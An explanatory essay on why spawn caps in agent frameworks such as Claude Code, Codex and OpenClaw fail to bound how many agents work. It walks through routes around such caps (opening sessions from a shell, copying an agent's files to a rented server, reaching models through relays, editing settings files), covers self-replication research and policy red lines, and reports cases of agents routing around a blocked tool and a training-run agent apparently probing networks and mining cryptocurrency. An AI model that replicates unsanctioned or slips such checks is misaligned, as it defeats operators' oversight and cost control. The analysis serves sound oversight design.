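# Why limits on spawning AI agents fail when agents can use a shell, a cloud account or outside agent services

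## How agents start other agents, and the caps placed on them

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model only produces text, but some of that text can be a tool call, a structured request to read a file, search the web or run a command. The software carries out the request and gives the model the result, and this repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another request. This software is the framework, which some writers call a harness. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is a well-known agent. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes it as a language model in a loop with access to files, a browser, outside services and a shell. A shell is the text interface through which people and programs give commands to an operating system.

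Many frameworks also give the model a tool that starts another agent, called a subagent. The orchestrator, which is either part of the framework or the lead agent within it, starts the subagents, keeps track of them and collects their results. Delegation helps because a model works from a limited amount of text, its context window, and tends to become less reliable as logs, search results and failed attempts fill it. OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex, calls this problem "context pollution" and "context rot". A subagent can do the work that generates this material in its own context window and return only a summary. Several subagents can also work at the same time, some of them on cheaper models.

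Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw (an agent framework that people use through chat apps) all limit how agents start other agents. A spawn cap limits how deeply agents may nest, how many may run at once or how many may start in all. The framework applies the cap to its own spawning tool. The cap bounds the number of agents if that tool is the only way one agent can put another to work, but it may bound much less than it appears to if the agent also has a shell, a login to a cloud provider or an account with an outside agent service.

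### One spawn, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to review a change to a website, and the model plans to give the security questions to a separate subagent. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* documents the steps that follow. The model calls a tool named Agent and includes a message summarizing the task. Before starting the subagent, the framework checks the session's permission rules, which can forbid particular kinds of subagent, and the number of subagents already running. If 20 are running, the call fails with an error message that includes an instruction not to retry. The model can start subagents again once the count drops. The framework usually doesn't need to check depth at this point, because a subagent on the lowest permitted layer isn't given the Agent tool.

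If the call passes, the framework starts a second loop for the subagent. The subagent gets a fresh context window containing its own standing instructions, the delegation message and, in most cases, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the code's state. It doesn't get the main conversation, though a variant called a fork copies all of it. The subagent makes its own tool calls and model requests, and those requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation's. By default, it runs in the background while the main conversation continues.

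When the subagent finishes, its last message becomes its report. Claude Code scans the report for text that imitates the framework's own messages, adds a header marking it as a subagent's words with no authority from the user, and passes it to the main model. The files the subagent opened and the commands it ran stay in a separate transcript.

Codex works in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, it starts the agents, routes later instructions to them, waits for every requested result and then returns one consolidated answer. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* describes a chain with more layers, in which each agent reports only to the agent that started it, and that parent merges its children's reports before sending its own upward. The lead agent at the top of a deep tree therefore reads only a handful of summaries, which need not show how many agents produced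 them. That number has to be found in the framework's records. OpenClaw also uses its records to stop work. When a user cancels an orchestrator, OpenClaw cancels all of its descendants as well.

### What a cap can count

A depth cap limits how many layers of subagents may exist below the main agent. A running cap limits how many subagents may run at once, and it must specify whether it covers all subagents in a session or only the direct children of each agent. A total cap limits how many subagents may start over a whole run, including those that have finished. An agent's fan-out is the number of agents it starts directly.

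These caps catch different accidents. An instruction such as "split this up among helpers" can pass from parent to child to grandchild, with each one starting more agents, until a depth cap ends the chain. A model that starts one subagent for every item on a long to-do list hits the cap on subagents running at once. Only a total cap stops a loop that spends all night starting one subagent, waiting for it to finish and starting the next, because the loop never nests subagents or runs more than one at a time.

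The first reason vendors give for capping subagents is money. Providers meter text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and every subagent reads and writes its own. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* warns that running several at once multiplies token use. OpenAI advised users to keep Codex's depth low, warning that a higher value can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated fan-out, which uses tokens, time and resources on the user's own computer. The model usually runs on the provider's servers, but the test suites and file searches that a coding subagent launches run on the programmer's machine, and twenty test suites at once will slow most laptops badly. OpenClaw says its limit on children prevents "runaway fan-out from a single orchestrator".

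These reasons all concern accidents and expense. None of them is about stopping a model that is working around the cap, so it may be unfair to call a cap a failure for not doing that.

### The documented limits

As of November 2026, Claude Code by default lets subagents nest three layers below the main conversation and lets 20 run at once in a session. Users can change both limits, and Anthropic says there is no limit on the total number of subagents over a session. Both limits are also recent. The cap on how many run at once requires version 2.1.217 or later, and the version was 2.1.322 by 12 November, when Soldani last checked the handbook against Anthropic's documentation. Soldani warns that limits change weekly.

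Claude Code doesn't always enforce its limit of 20 running subagents. When a finished subagent receives a new message, it resumes work and takes up a slot again without a check against the limit, so resumed subagents can push the count past 20. A fork that the user starts by hand also takes a slot, and the limit never blocks it. Claude Code doesn't enforce the limit at all while ultracode is on, a setting under which it plans a scripted workflow for every substantive task. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that a user who turns on ultracode has already opted in to large runs.

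Other features that start agents have their own limits. A dynamic workflow is a script that the model writes and the framework executes, and Anthropic says each run uses dozens to hundreds of agents. Workflows do cap the total number of agents. Inventive HQ's guide, written while workflows were still a research preview, gives limits of 16 agents at once, to bound the load on the local machine, and 1,000 per run, to prevent a runaway loop. Soldani's handbook also says Claude Code can delegate to as many as a thousand copies of itself in a single run, so the total cap seems not to have changed, but only the older guide gives the limit of 16.

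Agent teams are less strictly limited. In this experimental feature, off by default, a lead session supervises other full sessions as teammates. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* recommends three to five teammates for most work but sets no hard limit. Teammates can't start other teammates, but they can start subagents. A user could easily miss that, when teams are on, a new subagent starts as a teammate instead if the model gives it a name, which the model may do without being asked. The same tool call then falls outside the cap of 20.

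Codex began with much tighter limits. In May 2026, OpenAI documented a default limit of six open agent threads, where a thread is the conversation in which one agent works. The default depth was 1, so the main agent could start subagents, but those subagents could not start others. An English copy of the documentation from about June still listed both figures. The code for the depth setting, in *Add configurable agent spawn depth (#12251)*, rejects any depth below 1. OpenAI counts open threads rather than running ones, and its instructions mention closing threads whose agents have completed, so a finished agent probably counts toward the limit until Codex closes its thread.

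By about September, the depth setting had disappeared from OpenAI's published list of settings. The remaining cap limits how many spawned threads may be open in a session, not counting the main one. If the user sets no number, Codex chooses one that OpenAI doesn't state. OpenAI's sample configuration file (*示例配置*) uses 6. It is hard to tell whether an unlisted depth limit still exists. A post on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, quotes instructions for the newer spawning tool, under which a spawned agent has the same tools as its parent and can start subagents itself. If the quotation is accurate and there is no hidden limit, Codex agents can now nest to any depth, and the thread cap is the only limit on spawning.

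The conditions for starting subagents also changed over those months. In May, Codex started them only when the user explicitly asked. According to the later documentation, it also starts them when a project's instruction file or a skill (a packaged set of instructions) calls for delegation. In ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's hosted counterpart to Codex, the model can delegate on its own initiative at the Ultra setting. The requirement that a person ask for each batch of agents was an informal cap, and these changes have weakened it.

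OpenAI is also building a token limit that parent and child agents would share. *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)* (rka-oai, 2026), merged in June, defines a token budget covering all agent threads in one run. The sample configuration still marks it as under development and off by default.

OpenClaw has the most permissive defaults. Subagents can nest to depth 5, the highest value a user can choose, and each agent session can have five active children at a time. Each session can also have at most eight child runs executing at once. That limit should rarely matter with only five active children, but it becomes relevant if a user raises the number of children, which can go up to 20. Most importantly, OpenClaw gives every nested orchestrator its own execution budget, so its children don't use the root session's slots.

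### How large a capped tree can grow

Caps that apply to each agent separately multiply. Let every agent start b subagents and let the nesting go d layers deep. The first layer then holds b subagents, the second b × b, and so on down, and the whole tree below the main agent holds

N = b + b² + ... + b^d = b(b^d − 1) / (b − 1)

subagents, for any b above 1. OpenClaw's defaults are b = 5 and d = 5, which gives 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905. An operator who reads "at most 5 children per agent" in a settings file could be forgiven for expecting a much smaller number.

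Of the 3,905 subagents, 3,125 are in the lowest layer, and the other 780 are orchestrators that mostly divide up work and wait for reports. Cutting the depth from 5 to 4 therefore removes four fifths of the tree, while cutting the fan-out from 5 to 4 at the original depth leaves 1,364 subagents. At the permitted maximums of 20 children per agent and five layers, the formula gives 3,368,420, although the limit of eight executing runs per session would keep many of those in a queue. A provider's rate limits or an empty account would presumably end such a run long before the tree filled out. These totals are what the framework's own rules permit, not a forecast.

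A session-wide cap works differently because it counts agents regardless of the tree's shape. In Claude Code, twenty running subagents count as twenty whether they form one layer or three. The cap on running subagents keeps the tree small. The depth cap alone would not, because Anthropic documents no separate limit on how many children one agent may have, so a tree three layers deep could be any width.

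| Framework and date | Layers | Cap on agents at one time | Largest tree at one time, on defaults | Cap on total started |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code subagents, November 2026 | 3 | 20 running per session | 20, before exemptions | None |
| Codex, May 2026 | 1 | 6 open threads | 6 | None listed |
| Codex, about September 2026 | Not listed | Open threads per session | Not stated | None listed |
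| OpenClaw, current defaults | 5 | 5 active children per agent | 3,905 | None listed |

The last column matters because the figures in the column before it, including OpenClaw's 3,905, limit only how many agents exist at one moment. When a subagent finishes, another can take its place. If a cap allows c subagents at once and each lasts t minutes, about c × T / t of them can start in T minutes. With Claude Code's 20 places and subagents that take six minutes each, 200 can start in an hour, or 1,600 in an eight-hour day, without ever exceeding the cap. In May, Codex had an experimental tool that read a table and started one worker for every row. A table of 500 rows would produce 500 subagents, however long each one took, even if no more than six threads were ever open at once.

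### Loose caps and avoided caps

An operator may see more agents than expected for either of two reasons, which call for very different remedies. The first is that the cap may be loose by design, so that the framework handles every start but its rules allow more than the operator expected. Examples include OpenClaw's 3,905, ultracode, agent teams and the absence of a total cap on Claude Code's subagents. Resumed subagents are an odder case, because Claude Code adds them to the running count without checking that count against the limit, but Anthropic documented this exemption and could remove it. An operator who dislikes any of these rules can choose a smaller number or ask the vendor for a stricter rule, and the framework can enforce it.

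An agent avoids a cap when it starts another agent without triggering the cap's check. For instance, it might run a script that launches the other agent instead of using the spawning tool. The framework's count doesn't go up, so lowering the cap from 20 to 2 makes no difference.

A Claude Code session with a cap of 20 can have sixty agents at work without any of them having avoided the cap, because a few teammates, some resumed subagents and a workflow could account for all sixty within the documented rules. Showing avoidance requires evidence that particular agents were missing from the count, which has to come from a second record outside the framework, such as the model provider's request log.

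Claude Code enforces its depth cap by withholding the Agent tool from subagents on the lowest layer. According to Anthropic, a subagent there does its delegated work itself and returns one summary. A background subagent on that layer keeps its other tools for working on code, including Bash and PowerShell, which run shell commands, unless whoever defined the subagent has removed those tools.

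## What counts as a new agent

A cap on agents needs a unit to count, and processes are the wrong unit. Suppose a subagent on Claude Code's lowest layer uses its shell to run a project's tests, and the test program starts thirty processes. Those processes are not new agents. If the subagent uses the same shell to open a second session of Claude Code, it does add an agent, though the operating system may show only one more process.

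AI safety researchers use the term "self-replication" for several different acts, and the best known of them is much harder than anything an agent has to do to put another agent to work. Self-replication is therefore a poor unit for counting new agents.

### Weights, files and sessions

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model without its maker's help. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) defines an agent capable of self-replication as one that can break into another machine, copy its weights and framework there and get the model running. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested how close small models are to copying themselves onto cheap household devices such as Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters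 got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. A copy with its own weights doesn't need a provider, so it can't be switched off from a central point.

An agent can also copy itself without copying its model's weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 LessWrong post by eggsyntax, points out that everything that distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another fits in a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all. Anyone can download the framework, and the model stays on its provider's servers, where it answers requests from any valid account. In the post's example, Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to make a copy of itself. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her cloud account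 to rent a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies its files across and starts the new instance. There are now two BobClaws with the same personality, and creating the second did not require stealing the weights.

An agent's files are far smaller than a model's weights. eggsyntax allows a generous 1 megabyte for the files, including the agent's history, against 1 terabyte for the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the files would upload in about a second and the weights in more than nine days.

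In return, the copy depends on a company that hosts its server, a provider that answers its model requests and money to pay them both. eggsyntax lists each as a point where someone could shut the copy down, and compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, well below the harm a model with its own weights might do. eggsyntax later credited RepliBench, a set of replication tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), with describing the threat first. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) also describes agents that persist by starting new instances on rented machines and giving them keys, policies and memory, with no mention of weights. It calls the series of instances a lineage, which becomes hard to remove once new instances start faster than anyone takes old ones down.

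Opening another session on the same machine takes even less work, because the files and login are already there. The provider receives a second stream of requests. Most subagents are sessions like this, opened by the framework with different instructions. By contrast, an ordinary program, such as a test suite, doesn't use a model.

Researchers who study replication often care whether the copy is still the same agent. In *Persona self-replication experiment* (2026), a chatbot character running on OpenAI's GPT-4o specified what a successor should preserve, and the experimenters trained an unmodified GPT-4o on 50 conversations written to match. When the original was then asked to pick its own answer from a pair, it was right in 58 percent of 50 trials, which is statistically no better than guessing. It was right 98 percent of the time when the successor ran without the character's written prompt,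 so much of the likeness seems to have come from the prompt.

A cap doesn't have to depend on how faithful a copy is, because a subagent with entirely new instructions uses as many tokens and can change as many files as a perfect duplicate. The same post lists several possible meanings of "self", including the weights, the persona and the single instance, with an entry for what replication would look like for each. The entry for the instance, which is what spawn caps count, is a question mark.

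### A working test

An agent instance is one loop of model calls together with the context that has built up in it. Two loops with separate contexts are two instances, even if they use the same model and the same files. For the purposes of a cap, an instance counts as a further agent if it meets three conditions:

1. Software calls a language model in a loop, giving it the results of earlier steps.
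2. The model can act, because the software carries out its tool calls. Reading files or searching the web is enough.
3. It is working because of another agent's action.

The third condition excludes the main agent, which a person started, and the unrelated agents that other people run on the same provider's servers.

Let N be the number of agents that meet the test at a given moment, and let R be the number of those that the orchestrator started and counts. The difference, N − R, is the number of unregistered agents. Suppose the main agent starts four subagents with the spawning tool. One of them opens two sessions from the shell, and another sends a job to an outside service, where a single agent takes it up. R is 4 and N is 7. If one of the two shell sessions then uses its own spawning tool to start three subagents, N rises to 10. R is still 4, because an agent is registered only with a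 particular orchestrator, and these three are counted by that session's framework but not by the original orchestrator.

R may also differ from the number that a cap checks. Claude Code tracks teammates, so R includes them, but its cap of 20 doesn't cover them. A loose cap lets R grow, while an agent that avoids the cap adds only to N − R.

Both letters can also stand for totals over a whole run, and the two uses should be kept separate. If a loop starts subagents one at a time all night, N stays at 1 while the total number of subagents climbs into the hundreds.

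### Hard cases

A compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run, may start fifty processes to use all of a machine's processor cores. None of them calls a model, so N does not change. But a single process can run hundreds of agent loops, because each loop spends much of its time waiting for the provider to answer, and this raises N by hundreds. An operating system limit of forty processes would therefore stop the compiler but not the agents.

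A script that makes a thousand single model calls without tools is also not an agent. It might use a model to check whether each of a thousand customer reviews is a complaint, and record the answers. This could easily cost more than running a subagent, so an operator mainly worried about the bill needs a token budget as well as a cap on agents. If someone rewrites the script to carry out the commands in the model's replies and send back the results, the script becomes a small agent framework and each of the thousand conversations becomes an agent, even though the model is the same.

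A count of running agents doesn't warn the operator about agents scheduled to start later. Suppose that in the afternoon an agent schedules a job that will start another agent at midnight. A count at six in the evening correctly leaves the job out, because nothing calls a model until midnight. N then goes up by one, even if the agent that scheduled the job finished hours earlier. To see what is coming, an operator also needs a list of pending starts.

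Resuming a paused session brings back an existing agent with its old context. This raises the number of agents running but not the number ever started, so a cap on the total started would miss it. A cap on the number running should catch it, though Claude Code's does not. If an agent copies the saved conversation and resumes both copies, there are two agents, because each now builds up its own context. A session that a person started also counts if an agent later resumes it, because the agent caused its current work.

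A task sent to another company's agent adds at least one to N once an agent there begins work. The company's service might run the task in one loop or divide it among fifty, and the reply could look the same either way. When it does, N still has a definite value, but nobody on the sender's side knows it.

The hardest case is an existing agent, perhaps from a separate run, that another agent persuades to help. If it leaves somebody else's work to spend ten minutes on this task, the test counts it for those ten minutes, because the third condition concerns why an agent is working, not who started it. "Started by another agent" would be easier to check, and someone who only wants to know how many agents exist might prefer it. But an operator with a cap of 20 presumably wants to know how many agents are working on the task, and a recruited agent works on it just as a new one would.

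This choice leaves the boundary of what counts as a new agent unclear. An agent shouldn't count just because it reads a web page written by another agent and does its own job slightly differently as a result. It should count only if the other agent's action starts, resumes or requests the work, and even then some cases will remain arguable.

### What published definitions would cover

The best-known rule on the subject comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the participants agreed in Beijing, says that AI must not be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

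Whether a subagent falls under the rule depends largely on whether "AI system" means the model or the agent. If it means the model, a subagent isn't a copy, since the same model is answering one more stream of requests. The rule then doesn't cover an approved orchestrator's subagents, but it also doesn't cover BobClaw's duplicate or any session that an agent opens from a shell. If it means the agent, a subagent on the same model is a new system of similar ability. The rule requires both human approval and human assistance, and the user may have approved delegation in general but didn't help start this particular subagent. Under a strict reading, Claude Code therefore crosses the red line in its default configuration, although a subagent on a much weaker model might not.

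A third reading does separate registered from unregistered agents. An operator who sets a cap of 20 could be read as approving up to 20 subagents started through the spawning tool and nothing else. This is a sensible way to apply the rule, but it adds a condition that is not in the text.

Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *Persona self-replication experiment* describes a wave of chatbot characters in 2025 that spread by convincing users to run the prompts that recreated them, so the users both approved the copying and helped with it.

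Later texts word the rule differently but still don't settle what counts as a new agent. The Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, quoted in *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, lists autonomous replication and adaptation "without explicit human approval or permission" among severe risks. It drops the requirement of assistance, so a general permission to delegate would probably be enough. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) says more bluntly that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". The article also recommends that red lines be well defined and measurable, and acknowledges that its rules on weapons advice, defamation and discrimination are hard to define. It doesn't acknowledge this for self-replication, though "copies" seems at least as unclear.

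The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, gives as an example a ban on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating" without explicit human authorization. Any agent with a shell and a saved login can open another session, whether or not anyone authorized it. Because the ban is based on ability, it would cover most coding agents in use today if "replicating" includes opening a session. The campaign endorses no specific red line and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. In the United States, the summary of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from September 2026, avoids the problem by leaving replication out. The bill defines the systems it would ban by cognitive performance or by the ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

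Research definitions are more exact, but experiments can count something different from what their definitions describe. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines self-replication as deploying a complete replica, with weights, code and runtime environment, on other machines or clusters without human supervision. In one of its experiments, an agent had to keep an online question-answering service fast under heavy load, and could tell the cluster to run more replicas of the service. Claude Sonnet 4 created 20 replicas over ten trials and never exceeded what the task required, while Qwen-2.5-72b created 66 and exceeded it every time. Comparing the number created with the number needed is useful for setting a cap. But these replicas probably just waited for users' questions, and they would not count toward N unless each one also ran in a loop with tools. *Frontier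 AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes self-replication more loosely, as an agent transferring or deploying its system across computing resources, and lists an agent that disregards resource quotas among the dangers.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a legal registry of AI agents, contains the closest published match to R and N. It uses the word "replicant" for any agent that another agent creates, whether a copy of its creator or a subagent with a different function. Each replicant must be registered when it is created, under a policy that sets how many replicants an agent may create, to what depth, and on which models and machines. An agent created outside this structure still counts as a replicant, but an unregistered one.

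| Wording | Would it cover an approved orchestrator's subagents? | Would it cover unregistered agents? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| IDAIS, 2024 | Only if "system" means agent and the approval or assistance falls short | Only if "system" means agent |
| Seoul statement, 2024 | Probably not, if general permission is enough | Only if starting an agent is "replication" |
| World Economic Forum, 2025 | Unclear, with no stated exception for approval | Those that count as copies |
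| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | No | Only those with their own copied weights |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | Not if authorized | Yes, if starting an agent is "replicating" |
| eggsyntax, 2026 | No, unless they are copies placed elsewhere | Only copies of the agent's files running elsewhere |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | Not as replication | Not as replication |
| Blycha and colleagues, 2026 | Yes, as registered replicants | Yes, if another agent created them |

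Even the registry proposal does not cover an agent that another agent recruits, because nobody created the recruited agent for the purpose. Under Blycha and colleagues' scheme, banks, airlines and other participating organizations would refuse to deal with an unregistered replicant, and the registry could revoke the authority of the agent that created it. They concede that none of this would stop someone from copying a model with openly available weights onto hardware outside the scheme.

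## The argument that a cap in the framework does not bound the real number

A spawn cap limits R, the number of agents that the orchestrator started and counts. It limits N, the number actually at work, only if an agent has no way of putting another to work without adding to R. The argument that agents do have such a way rests on three premises:

1. The framework checks the cap only when a model calls the spawning tool.
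2. Running another agent takes a program, a machine, access to a model and an instruction, and an agent with general tools has all four or can get them.
3. The agent's other tools do not consult the counter that the cap uses.

If all three hold, R can stay below the cap while N keeps rising.

Let c be the cap, R the number of registered agents, U the number of unregistered agents, and N = R + U their total. The framework guarantees that R ≤ c, so N ≤ c + U, but the cap does not limit U. Suppose a Claude Code session has its full 20 subagents, and one of them opens three more sessions from its shell. Each new session has its own counter and may start 20 subagents. N can then reach 20 + 3 + 60 = 83, though no counter exceeds 20. Setting c to zero in the original session would remove its subagents, but its main agent could still open the three sessions, and N could reach 63.

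"Unbounded" here means only that the framework's cap does not set a maximum number of agents. Hardware and money still limit the number, and the model provider can too, because every agent needs to call a model.

### A guard at one door

The missing property is called complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists it among eight principles for designing protection: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They pictured a wall around each object worth protecting, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard is useful only because the wall blocks other ways in.

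A spawn cap is easy to bypass because the framework checks only one tool. The operator wants to limit the work done by models, but agents can also get that work done through the shell.

Saltzer and Schroeder applied the principle to recovery and maintenance as well as to normal operation. Claude Code's failure to check resumed subagents would therefore violate it even if no agent ever used the shell. They wrote that the principle also implies that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. This is difficult when an agent opens a session with its user's saved login, because every request reaches the provider from the same account, whichever agent caused it.

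Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A designer who finds a violation should ask whether the trouble it could cause is already accounted for or doesn't matter. A spawn cap's lack of complete mediation is therefore a reason to examine the cap closely, but doesn't by itself prove that the cap is useless.

### Anderson's three tests

In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) had already turned the idea into a specification. He was writing for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though some of them could program it and might be hostile. He proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a running program to use data, a device or another program. The mechanism had to be tamper proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough to analyze and test.

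*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied these tests to defenses for coding agents. A rule written into the model's prompt failed all three, because the model may not follow it, other text in the prompt can override it, and nobody can verify in advance what a neural network will do with it. A spawn cap does better because the framework enforces it in code. If the cap applies to a call and has already been reached, the spawning tool won't start another subagent, whatever the model writes.

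A spawn cap does not check every attempt to start an agent. On an ordinary computer, a program can start another only through the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, so a limit in the kernel covers every process. Li and colleagues mapped the functions of an operating system onto their counterparts in agents, and they listed two ways to start a process, spawning a subagent and starting a child process through the shell. The cap covers only subagents. They also wrote that no limit applies to the depth of processes and subagents. That is too strong for subagents alone, since Claude Code has a documented limit of three layers, but it seems right for the two taken together.

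Whether an agent can change a cap depends on where the operator keeps it. Users can change Claude Code's limits, and an agent that runs with the user's permissions may be able to change whatever the user can. Li and colleagues found that agents in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent) could all rewrite their own settings files in the most permissive mode, but did not show that the programs would adopt the new values.

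Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the general problem with the example of a user named O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could read a file, one must check whether O'Hara has permission to read it, can change that permission, or can change who may change it. An operator can stop an agent from changing its limit by storing the limit where the agent can't write, so tampering is easier to fix than the missing check on the shell.

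The code that compares a count with a limit is small enough to verify. It takes a few lines, whereas Anderson was worried about operating systems with more than 100,000 instructions. But the operator needs to verify that no agent starts without going through that code, and this claim is too large to verify because it depends on every tool, plugin and script within the agent's reach, as well as the framework's own exemptions from the cap.

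### Could the framework check more widely?

Premise 1, that the framework checks the cap only at the spawning tool, is true of current products, but vendors could change this. A vendor could design its program to look for a parent session at startup and join that session's count instead of starting its own. If a subagent then opened another Claude Code session from the shell, the new session would use up one of the original 20 places. This would probably catch the most common case, since an agent is most likely to open the program that is already installed.

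The count would still rely on the new agent's software to report the agent. Another vendor would have no reason to build that reporting into its framework, and neither would someone writing a short script that calls a model in a loop. A session on a rented server wouldn't find the parent. The conclusion therefore still follows if premise 1 is weakened to "only cooperating software checks the cap".

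### Taking the tools away

Premise 2 is that an agent with general tools has, or can get, everything it needs to run another agent. This is usually true on a programmer's laptop. The framework is already installed, the laptop can run it, and the model can write the new agent's instructions. Access to a model is the scarcest of the four requirements, but the user's login, which gives that access, is normally on the laptop too.

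Li and colleagues found that all three frameworks separated secrets poorly. A process could read the environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts) of another process belonging to the same user. These often include API keys, which work like passwords for paid services. Subagents also had as much access as their parents. In all 45 runs, a subagent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could.

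An operator can make premise 2 false by limiting the agent's access. An agent that can only read and edit text files in one folder, with no shell, browser or credentials, can't run a program or reach a model by itself. If nothing else on the machine acts on those files, N equals R and the cap bounds both. This restriction follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its job requires.

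Removing shell access makes a coding agent less useful. It can't run the tests, so it has to guess whether its changes work. People use agents instead of chatbots largely because an agent can try something, read the error and try again.

A less drastic option keeps the shell but cuts it off from models. The framework runs outside the sandbox (an isolated environment for the agent's commands) and makes the model requests from there, while the shell inside has no network connection and no key. The agent can still run tests that don't need the network. But hiding the key is not enough if the shell can reach the model through a relay. In Li and colleagues' experiments, each framework ran inside a container with no route to the internet, and a relay outside held the API key and passed requests to the model. A program in that container would never see the key, but it could presumably send requests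 to the relay just as the framework did. Zhou and Freeman's tests on household devices suggest that the machine may also be able to run a small model itself, which would need no key.

Anderson considered a similar remedy for human users, which was to let them enter only fixed transactions and not write programs. He thought the threat would then be "reduced but unfortunately not eliminated", because users could still probe the remaining commands for flaws. An agent that has no shell but can send email or file support tickets may not need a flaw, because it might reach another company's agent through ordinary use of those tools.

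Premise 2 is therefore false for an agent with a few narrow tools and no way to reach other agents. But it is true of most coding agents as people use them, and the caps in Claude Code and Codex apply to those agents.

### Filtering commands

The obvious objection to premise 3 (that other tools don't check the counter) is that the framework runs the shell commands and so can read them. Whenever a command starts an agent, the framework could add to the count or refuse the command. This works when the command is easy to recognize, such as one that opens Claude Code by name.

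Filtering shell commands to block new agents can't work in general, because a program's text doesn't determine what the program will do. The command to run a project's tests looks the same whether the tests check a calendar or open a new agent session. A filter could read the tests too, but they may call other programs or download instructions after the filter has finished.

It is also mathematically impossible for a filter to decide correctly, for every program, whether the program will ever start an agent. If such a filter existed, someone could take any program P that starts no agents and add a final step that starts one when P finishes. The filter's answer for the combined program would then show whether P ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program. Any real filter must therefore let some agent-starting programs through, refuse some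 harmless ones, or sometimes fail to give an answer.

It is reasonable to refuse some harmless programs. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that systems permit only what someone has approved. A mistake in an approved list blocks something harmless, and a user soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden commands lets something through, and nobody may notice. But the approved list has to be very narrow. If it includes running the tests, and the agent is allowed to edit the tests, then the agent can run anything it can write. An operator who closes that gap is again taking tools away, which makes the agent less useful.

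A second model can judge each command instead. Li and colleagues tested such monitors in Claude Code and Codex. Both blocked the action when the monitor's reply failed, and together they approved 44 of the 45 harmless actions that reached them. But the monitors read text that the agent controls, and the researchers did not try to mislead them. A good monitor might catch most attempts to start an agent, but it would estimate what each command will do rather than count agents.

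Models sometimes move from a guarded tool to an unguarded one. Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the project folder. In all five of Li and colleagues' runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, and in four of them the file tool had already blocked the attempt. The rule limited file writes rather than spawning, but the arrangement is the same because one tool performs the check and another can reach the same result without it.

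### Caps meant only for accidents

The best defense of spawn caps is probably that vendors never claimed the caps limit the real number of agents, since their stated reasons for capping subagents all concern accidents and expense. This defense is largely correct.

A cap serves its purpose if it stops a model from starting 500 subagents for a list of 500 items, regardless of how many agents the model could have started through the shell.

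Saltzer and Schroeder made the same distinction. They observed that unprotected systems often contain features that prevent mistakes, but wrote that "it would be a mistake to claim that such systems provide any security". Anderson found that the systems of his day gave limited protection against accidents and almost none against deliberate attempts.

It is a mistake to infer from a cap of 20 that at most 20 agents are running. An operator who does this when estimating costs may get a larger bill than expected. The cap is also almost no evidence that agents haven't replicated, because an agent that copied itself to a rented server would leave R unchanged.

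Saltzer and Schroeder also thought that mistake prevention could be good enough that anyone who got past it had probably acted deliberately. That inference is weaker for language models. The model in Gemini CLI may have been neither careless nor hostile when it used the shell to write a file after another tool rejected the request. When Claude Code refuses to start a subagent, the error message includes an instruction not to retry, but a model could read that as applying only to the spawning tool.

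A cap can therefore miss accidents as well. A model that writes a script to open an agent session for each of 500 files makes the same mistake as one that calls the spawning tool 500 times, but the cap applies only to calls to the spawning tool.

### Whether models will try

The three premises concern what an agent can do. Someone could accept all three and still object that models won't try to start agents beyond the cap. An incident at the Chinese technology company Alibaba is relevant to this objection, although it involved no additional agents.

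*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how an Alibaba team built ROME, a model designed to work as an agent. The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well as a model attempts tasks. ROME attempted its tasks in sandboxes. One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

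The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several runs with no clear pattern in their timing, so it compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs recorded the agent initiating the steps that led to the traffic.

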